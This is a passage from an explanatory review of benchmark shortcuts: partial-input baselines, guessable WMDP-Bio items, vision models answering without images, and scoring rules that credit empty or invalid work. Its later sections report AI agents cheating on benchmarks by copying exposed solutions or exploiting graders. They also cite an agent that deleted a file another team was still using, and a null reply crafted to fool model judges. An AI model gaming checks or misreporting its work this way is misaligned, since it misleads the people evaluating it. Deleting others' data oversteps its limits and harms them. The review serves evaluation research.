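Alternatively, the researcher can ask an existing model to answer the reduced items. A high score shows that the model can answer without the hidden part, perhaps by using general knowledge, familiarity with how people write exam questions, or memory of leaked items. A low score is less informative, because the model may not know the pattern or may decline to answer.

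Prompting a model and training it can give very different results when the question is hidden. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed Qwen3-4B, a small language model, only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions. The model scored 23% when they prompted it without training and 41% after they trained it on such items, while guessing would score 10%.

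### Inference without the premise

The best-known early results concern SNLI, an inference benchmark. Crowd workers read a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The task is to identify which of the three kinds a hypothesis is, which should be impossible without the caption.

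Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that was given only the hypotheses from SNLI, as single words and adjacent word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common of the three labels. On MNLI, whose hypotheses workers wrote in the same way but from more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

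The cues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to write a true sentence was to make the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal" or "beach" to "outdoors". For a sentence that might be true, workers added a detail or a purpose. For a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was another cue, since sentences that might be true tended to be long and true ones short.

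They may have picked up some of this from the instructions. The sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with true sentences in SNLI.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten inference datasets, with the premise hidden. Their neural classifier got 69.0% on SNLI. It beat a baseline of always giving the most common label on six datasets, but did no better than giving every item the same label on the other four. On one dataset about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which had the premise.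 Workers had written the hypotheses for only two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and these showed the largest gains relative to the baseline score.

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems, given the premise as well, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems "rely heavily" on the cues. That may be true, but a system that used only the same cues as the classifier would have got almost none of the hard items right, so the 72.7% score is also good evidence that the system was using the premise.

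Having a language model write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes classifiers trained on SNLI's hypotheses and tested on hypotheses written by GPT-4. Without the premise, a BERT classifier got 88% of GPT-4's items right, compared with 72% of SNLI's. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same kinds of telltale patterns as the crowd workers', but to a greater degree.

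### Answering from the options alone

Hiding the question in a multiple-choice test shows whether a model can find the right answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues). They did not train the models, but included 5 to 25 solved examples in each prompt. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 chose correctly among four options 58.5% of the time.

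They then tried to find out how the models did this. To test for memory, they showed the models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer copied into all four places. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models hardly ever beat the baseline. To test whether the models could recognize the correct answer on its own, they asked about one option at a time. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when shown all the options, so the models must have been comparing the options.

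The third test had the model guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. This did about as well as answering from the options directly. Of 43 ARC items on which LLaMA-2 guessed a usable question and reached the right answer, the guess had the same meaning as the original question in 42%. Some of the success therefore came from inferring the question from the options, which is one reason why success without the question doesn't settle whether a model uses a surface cue when it has the question.

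The trained classifier of Chandak and colleagues did much better than chance on many benchmarks. Cohen's kappa makes the figures comparable:

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, revised | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
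| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

MMLU-Pro is meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten answer options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo generated the extra wrong answers. The classifier's accuracy rose slightly, even though more options should make guessing harder. The added options are probably recognizable as GPT-4 Turbo's work.

Training also exposes cues that prompting misses. GoldenSwag's developers selected its items from HellaSwag partly to make them harder to answer without the question. Prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scores 93%, higher than on HellaSwag.

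The 83% on the revised TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because anyone who recognizes one of the two options as a superstition can answer correctly without the question, and the benchmark is meant to test that knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues similarly point out that when a program filters out truthfulness pairs that a language model can answer from the options, the model is largely drawing on what it knows about the world. Their own classifier did well above chance on style alone, so the 83% probably reflects both style and knowledge, but it does not show how much of each.

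Chandak and colleagues treat their accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question. Kappa is a safer lower bound because accuracy includes lucky guesses. As a remedy for such shortcuts, they propose removing the answer options and having models write their own answers.

### A test of dangerous knowledge

On most benchmarks, shortcuts make a model look better than it is, but on WMDP they make it look more dangerous. WMDP's biology section, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option questions written by experts about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Researchers use it to check whether safeguards have removed such knowledge from a model.

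In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about risky biology. They needed WMDP-Bio to test whether the models lacked that knowledge, but found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, while guessing would get 25%.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so leaked items are unlikely to explain its score. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 items, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a shortcut-resistant version.

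| Model | All items | The 405 guessable items | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered text | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Trained with a strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Trained with a weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Both filtered models did worse than the rule of choosing the longest answer, which uses no biology. The 40% in the first column is therefore weak evidence that the filtered models kept a fair amount of dangerous knowledge, even though it is well above 25%. A developer who, for example, adds more safeguards whenever a model scores above 40% would be reacting partly to how the answers were written.

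On the 868 remaining items, the filtered models still scored about nine points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues also used a format in which the model never sees the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. In this format, the filtered models scored near chance. The format is harder for other reasons too, but the result suggests that much of the nine-point margin on the 868 items came from comparing options.

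Answering the guessable items does depend partly on knowing biology, however. Strong filtering, which removed biology documents from the training data, lowered accuracy on them by 24 points and on the others by less than nine. If models were guessing only from the style of the answers, the filtering should have made little difference. More likely, some of the wrong options are false statements about biology, so a model that knows the subject can reject them without seeing the question. Dropping all 405 items therefore also removes some that test what WMDP is meant to test.

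Another experiment shows that the score can depend only weakly on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false documents about biology, expecting their scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit patterns in the test.

A model may also score low only because it is bad at multiple-choice tests, and someone may mistake that for safety. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the 868 items, and the gap of roughly ten points between them remained. That gap is better evidence of missing knowledge than either score alone.

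### Questions about images that are not there

Vision-language models take text and images as input, and their developers test them with questions about pictures, scans and videos. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran such tests without the images. They still prompted the model to answer based on the image and, on the multiple-choice tests, to choose exactly one option.

When asked 200 open questions in 20 categories without images, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate and a crowd of 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage.

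They then tested four models that were at the frontier in late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the six benchmarks were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). For each combination they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

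This ratio needs the chance level beside it. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes/no questions, so a model that flips a coin gets about 50%. If the same model gets 80% with the images, its mirage score is 62.5%, although the text gave nothing away. A better measure subtracts the chance level g from both accuracies:

share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g)

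This is the same as dividing one kappa by the other. Asadi and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate it for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have up to five options, so g is about 20%. They describe MMMU-Pro as having four options, which makes g 25%.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
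| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
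| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Over these nine combinations, the average falls from 63% to 47%, which is still high for tests of vision. The correction for MMMU-Pro is uncertain because Chandak and colleagues describe the benchmark as having ten options. If this version also has ten, the last three figures become 57%, 68% and 49%.

The table also conflicts with the claim in *Mirage* that, for every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points to an accuracy of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a different run. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with images on all three benchmarks and the worst without them, either because it was worse at guessing or more often failed to give a usable answer.

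Some of the accuracy without images may come from memorized training data. The prompts named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name should not help a model that was not trained on these items or similar ones.

### A text-only model reads chest X-rays

The most widely quoted result in *Mirage* concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. As a baseline, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and the radiologists' average by more than ten percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions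 before this training.

How the questions were written helps explain this. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote them from radiologists' reports, without using the X-rays. More than a third of the questions ask about absent findings. Radiologists' reports routinely mention that certain findings are absent, so a model can probably learn which of these are usually the right answer. It can also learn which diseases are common and how GPT-4o words wrong options.

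The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds. Pal and colleagues' human readers were three residents, doctors still in training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best of them got 77.3%. Unlike the text-only model, the residents had not practiced on 100,000 questions by the same writer, and as far as is known, neither had the frontier models. The text-only model shows that a system can do very well on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray, but not how the other systems got their answers.

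Pal and colleagues reported that MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.8% on the same 200 cases, and called this the first time an AI had consistently exceeded expert readers of chest X-rays. If a model that cannot see the images can also beat the residents, beating them is no longer much evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

### When the model knows that the image is missing

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. They tested GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In the guessing condition, they told the model that the image had been removed and instructed it to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge".

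Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

Asadi and colleagues think the warning makes the model cautious, so it relies on clues it can point to in the question, such as an implausible option. Without the warning, they think, it invents an image that would fit a likely answer, using patterns it learned from similar questions. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores. The added instruction also required a reason for the chosen answer, which may have changed the results by itself, and they tested only one model.

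Whatever the cause, the usual check can miss items that a model can answer without the image. It is safer to run the test under several prompts and use the highest score, since any score above chance shows that the text contains clues to the answers. The trained classifiers suggest that even the highest score understates how many items can be answered without the image. Chandak and colleagues trained one on MMMU-Pro without the images or the questions, and it got 51%, slightly more than any of the three frontier models in the table got with the questions.

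Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study "damning" and took the X-ray result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". Asadi and colleagues are more careful and say they do not claim that models never use images. Their figures support this caution, since adding the images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points in the nine combinations above.

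Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that a model answering without seeing the image may be relying on patterns in the text alone, or may be forming something like an image internally and answering from that. They looked for signs of this in two open models by training classifiers on the models' internal states, recorded while an image was present. The classifiers tried to distinguish responses that hardly changed when the image was removed from those where the model said it could not answer without it. The classifiers did best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little text to guess from.

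If Ben-Levi and colleagues are right, cleaning up a benchmark's wording would only stop models from guessing answers from the text. But they offer the distinction as a hypothesis, and their labels are rough. A model that reads an X-ray correctly, and would also have guessed correctly, can give the same response with and without the image. It would then be labeled as ignoring the image.

### Blank images and refusals

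Later work has tested models with images that don't help answer the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports that 14 vision-language models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases. The test had about 19,000 samples from ten fields, including blank and unrelated images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training meant to make models refuse in such cases.

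A model should refuse to answer when a user's X-ray fails to upload, but refusals interfere with tests that hide the image. A model that refuses every item scores zero, even if the text alone reveals half the answers. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), for example, two-choice items come in pairs that ask the same question about two images with opposite answers. Without the images, a model that gives the same valid answer to both items in each pair must get exactly half right. GPT-4o scored close to zero because almost none of its replies were in the required format.

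GPT-4o got about 66% of these items right with the real images. When shown a plain gray image instead, it still gave valid answers and got 50% right, so seeing the real images added about 16 points. The benefit appears to be 66 points if the comparison is with no image at all, where GPT-4o scored about zero.

The same caution applies to benchmarks that appear to pass the test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces one on which removing the image lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 points, even for the easiest version of the questions. A test of vision should show a large drop like this, provided that the models still gave answers without the image. Any score from items with the question or image hidden should be reported with the share of valid answers. Where many answers are invalid, a classifier trained on the text alone is a better check because it always gives an answer.

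## Scoring rules that credit empty answers and wrong methods

A program can easily score an item with a few fixed answers by checking which one the system chose. Many newer benchmarks instead ask for a sentence, a piece of software or a completed task, such as a changed flight booking. Their developers must decide what counts as correct, and a poorly designed scoring rule can credit a system that did nothing or that reached the right answer by a method that doesn't support it.

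### Three kinds of scoring rule

The simplest rule matches words. If the Sally story has no answer options, a program could mark any reply containing "basket" as correct. It would accept "in the box, not the basket" and "either the basket or the box". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, include both errors in a checklist for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. They applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, the scoring program searched the database log for a certain command but did not check that it had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

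Some safety tests count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". A model can use the phrase and then answer anyway, or refuse in words that are not on the list. To find out how often this happens, people have to label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the search results. Cohen's kappa is a better measure for this comparison than raw agreement, which can be high simply because most of the replies are refusals.

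Other scoring rules ignore the wording and check the end result, such as the final number in a math problem, the state of a database, or whether a program passes a set of tests. These checks can miss errors that nobody thought to test for. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, tested each program on random numbers but always in the same arrangement. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. They also cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, whose tests passed some repairs that did not fix the bug. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

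Developers can also have another language model judge the answers. A model judge can accept a paraphrase and assess a long essay, which the other rules do badly, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, have no answer, and the model judge accepted empty replies to those tasks as correct. All three kinds of rules can also lower scores by rejecting correct work.

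### Systems that do nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should recognize this and leave the booking alone, so the scoring program checks that the database is unchanged.

An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

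The 38% cannot be subtracted from other scores as if it were a chance level. Out of 100 airline tasks, 38 are impossible. The GPT-4o agent passed 35, and all of these could have been possible tasks, or none of them. Separate scores for the two groups would show how many of each it passed. Contrast pairs would also work. If each request to change a non-refundable ticket were paired with the same request for a refundable one, and the agent had to get both right, doing nothing would earn no credit.

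τ-bench unintentionally gave credit for doing nothing. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a deliberate attempt to win with a "null model", which gives the same reply to every instruction. The reply was unrelated to the instructions, but model judges preferred it or rated it highly on three popular benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each reply with one from a reference model, its win rate was 86.5% after a correction for length. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results show that a model could get a top score without responding to the instructions, though not that ordinary models were winning in this way, since the reply was designed to mislead the judges used in 2024.

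A null system belongs in every battery because open-ended tasks have no obvious chance level. Readers of an airline-task score will probably assume that a useless agent would get 0%. Running a null system takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to report null-system results, but found none for SWE-Lancer, BIRD or Cybench, three of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

It helps to run several simple baselines, such as one that returns nothing, one that always gives the same plausible reply, and one that refuses everything. Their scores should appear separately for each subtest, because an average could hide a high score on one of them.

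A null score can be high even when the scoring is sound. A model that refuses every request will do well on a test of whether it gives dangerous advice, and the remedy is to also report how often it refuses harmless requests. A low null score, in turn, does not guarantee that a benchmark is sound. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an idle agent would presumably earn nothing, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs, because the benchmark did not protect its tests from the agent.

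### Right answers from invalid methods

A system can also do a lot of work, give the right final answer, and still not have solved the problem. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied this in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a solution "hacked" if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. An unusual method is fine if it is valid. They ask three questions about each solution:

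1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it avoid the capability in question, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

Checking individual cases can be valid in one problem and invalid in another. Testing possible roots of an equation is valid if the candidates cover every possibility, but generalizing from a few cases is not, even when the answer happens to be right. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, so a model that tried the first ten values might conclude that it is always prime. But at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

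Ren and colleagues had a panel of three language models look for such shortcuts. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These percentages include flagged solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure the share of credited answers that were undeserved. Part of the increase is also due to the choice of models, because the harder problems went to eleven models, including weak ones, while the easy problems went only to strong ones. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rate still rises from 2.2% to 26.3%.

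Difficulty does not explain all of the variation. PHYBench is among the hardest sets in the study, but its rate was only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. PHYBench asks for formulas, which Ren and colleagues suggest may be harder to guess and check than whole numbers and names.

To see how much the shortcuts add to a score, they calculate a derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the panel has not flagged the solution:

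adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged)

On the contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam combined, GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those correct answers. Excluding the flagged answers, its adjusted accuracy is 38.0% (48.1% × 0.79).

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
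| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models but only the third-highest adjusted accuracy. Its position behind Gemini may be an artifact of the judging rules. Gemini was one of the three judges, and no model judged its own solutions, so flagging a Gemini solution required votes from both other judges. Flagging a solution from GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3, which were not judges, required only two votes out of three.

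### How far to trust the detector

Ren and colleagues compared the panel with scientists who had doctorates in the relevant subjects, and it agreed with them on about 75% of solutions. A detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 65%, the share of solutions they considered valid. The panel's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.45.

It flagged 63 of the 103 solutions the experts considered invalid, a recall of 61%, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 valid ones. The experts' labels are also uncertain, because only one expert judged each solution.

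Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 40 invalid solutions and wrongly flagged only 32 valid ones. But that balance depends on how common invalid solutions are, and 35% of the solutions the experts saw were invalid. If the panel keeps the same error rates on other solutions, it will flag too many when fewer than about 30% are invalid, because there are then more valid solutions to flag by mistake.

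If the panel makes errors at the same rates on GPT-5.5's correct answers as on the experts' sample, a flagged share of 21.0% corresponds to a true share of only about 9%, and the adjusted accuracy should be about 44%, not 38.0%. This correction is also uncertain, because the panel's false alarm rate varies between sets of problems. The panel wrongly flagged 17% of the valid solutions in the experts' sample, but it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to the textbook problems, so its false alarms must be much rarer there. The 38.0% is therefore a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction.

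### Obtaining an answer and deriving it

One might object that numerical search is itself a capability. Scientists and engineers often use computers to search for solutions, and people don't generally consider this cheating.

The main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* supports this objection. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as invalid because the model searched instead of using number theory, and checked only that the product matched. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer, as long as the model identified the primes and multiplied them correctly. The solution therefore seems to pass the third of their questions.

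The objection does not cover guesses that fit only some of the conditions. In chemistry, 60% of the flagged solutions involved proposing an answer, often from memory, and checking only that it was consistent with the data, which other compounds might also have fit. In physics, 66% involved guessing the form of a formula instead of deriving it. Neither method gives a good reason to think the answer is right, even when it is.

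So a benchmark score can support the claim that a system can obtain the answer, or the separate claim that it can derive the answer. Which claim matters depends on how the score is used.

| Use of the score | Is obtaining the answer enough? |
|---|---|
| Getting answers that are easy to check, such as the factors of a number | Yes |
| Getting answers that nobody can easily check | Only if the new problems are about as easy to guess as the test items |
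| Writing proofs, or teaching students how to solve problems | No |
| Claiming that a system can reason about physics | No |
| Estimating what an attacker could do with a system | Usually, if the attacker could use the same method outside the test |

A model that gives a flagged solution may still be able to derive the answer. To test this, Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy on a set of hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. They therefore lost credit mostly for solutions that the panel would have flagged anyway, and mostly did not replace those solutions with valid ones.

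On the math contest problems, however, one version of the instruction raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could apparently derive some answers they had previously guessed. In physics, one version lowered adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%, as models gave up on problems they could have solved. These figures depend on the same panel of judges, and a model given the rules might present a guess as a derivation.

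### An audit of agents

An agent with a web browser and access to files may be able to find the answer instead of guessing. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real setting. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can search the web for advice but cannot download a fix that has not been written yet.

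Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks. A trace is the record of what an agent did during one run. They looked for a chain of three events:

1. **Exposure:** the test makes something available that can earn points without the intended capability, such as a published solution.
2. **Use:** the agent takes advantage of it.
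3. **Misleading credit:** the resulting score overstates the capability.

In one run on AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, the agent had to design an efficient network for sorting numbers. It submitted the best known design, which is public, and showed no sign of having searched for one itself. The scoring program gave it full marks. This run has all three parts of the chain: an exposed answer, its use in the submission, and misleading credit. An agent that opens a hidden file but does not use it in its submission gains nothing, and Shao and colleagues do not count such a run as misleading. Credit can also be misleading when the agent uses no exposed answer, as when a scoring program gives full marks to an empty submission.

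A language model judged the evidence and had to cite specific places in the trace, the submission and the scoring record. On 53 hand-labeled traces, 94% of its positive findings were right, and it caught 76% of the runs in which the agent had copied from a source.

The results varied widely between benchmarks. On Frontier Science, which is supposed to test independent scientific analysis, 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) were misleading, mostly because the agent found the paper behind the question and copied from it. These 494 traces were all successful runs, selected from 960 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed in 283 of its 480 attempts (59%). The audit found 65.0% of those passes misleading, which leaves about 99, or 21% of its attempts. GPT-5.5 might have passed some of the other runs without the paper, so 21% is not an estimate of what it could do on its own.

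AutoLab had a similar rate, 24 of 36 traces. On the remaining benchmarks the rate was at most 21.7%, and several had no misleading traces. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 misleading traces in the audit, and without it the overall rate falls from 18% to about 5%. Even 5% is not a typical rate for agent benchmarks, because Shao and colleagues picked the traces from five of the benchmarks because they looked suspicious.

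### The size of the gap

A misleading trace may have gained a little from the shortcut or a lot. Shao and colleagues measure this with

score gap = score with the shortcut − score without it

on a scale from 0 to 1. They could calculate it only where they had a fair comparison, such as a second run after somebody had repaired the flaw. That left five cases:

| Case | Score gap |
|---|---|
| WildClawBench: the scoring program accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
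| EdgeBench: a flaw in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench: feedback that revealed the target | 0.835 |
| A test of finding causes in data, where the order of the variables gave the answer away | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: the agent could find the source paper | 0.447 |

These gaps are not averages for whole benchmarks. Shao and colleagues already knew something had gone wrong in each case, and they had built the test with the ordered variables themselves to see whether their method worked on it. The two EdgeBench figures come from its developers, who found the flaws while building the benchmark.

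The effect on a benchmark's average also depends on how many runs are affected. In the WildClawBench sample, 6 of 105 traces were misleading. Even if all six had the maximum gap of 1.00, they would have raised the sample's average by less than 0.06.

On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the other runs averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of removing access to the answer, but the two groups may have differed in other ways that also affected it.

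### Some models cheat much more than others

A flawed scoring rule can produce a wrong ranking if it raises some systems' scores more than others'. Suppose two agents can each do half the tasks honestly, but one also gets credit for half of the remaining tasks by cheating. That agent scores 75% and the other scores 50%, although they are equally capable.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found differences of this kind on a cybersecurity benchmark with 23 tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. One model did not cheat at all, while cheating multiplied some models' scores by up to five. The number of runs implies that each model attempted each task once under each set of instructions, so the largest ratios may be based on only a few passes. Increasingly severe warnings against cheating reduced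 the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models sometimes cheated more under the stricter instructions.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a slightly older model, cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

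These rates measure how often models cheat, not how much cheating inflates their scores. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scoring program. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file would raise a benchmark score only if the scoring program checked for free space and nothing else. Given these rates, though, a flawed benchmark is unlikely to inflate every model's score equally, because a model that cheats in most runs has many more chances to get undeserved credit than one that rarely cheats.

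Cheating rates should also be compared with a baseline agent that does nothing. Such an agent would presumably never cheat, so it would rank first with a rate of 0%. Astra's 0.8% is unlikely to be due to inactivity, because it has strong results on other benchmarks. For a weak model, however, a low cheating rate means little unless it is reported with the share of tasks the model completed honestly.

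## Whether a tested system really uses the shortcut

A baseline that scores well without the capability shows that a benchmark contains a shortcut, but not that another system uses it. Suppose a keyword rule gets 80% of the items right and a language model gets 90%. The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model is following the same keywords or is solving the items as intended and agreeing with the rule because both are usually right.

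### What partial-input baselines leave open

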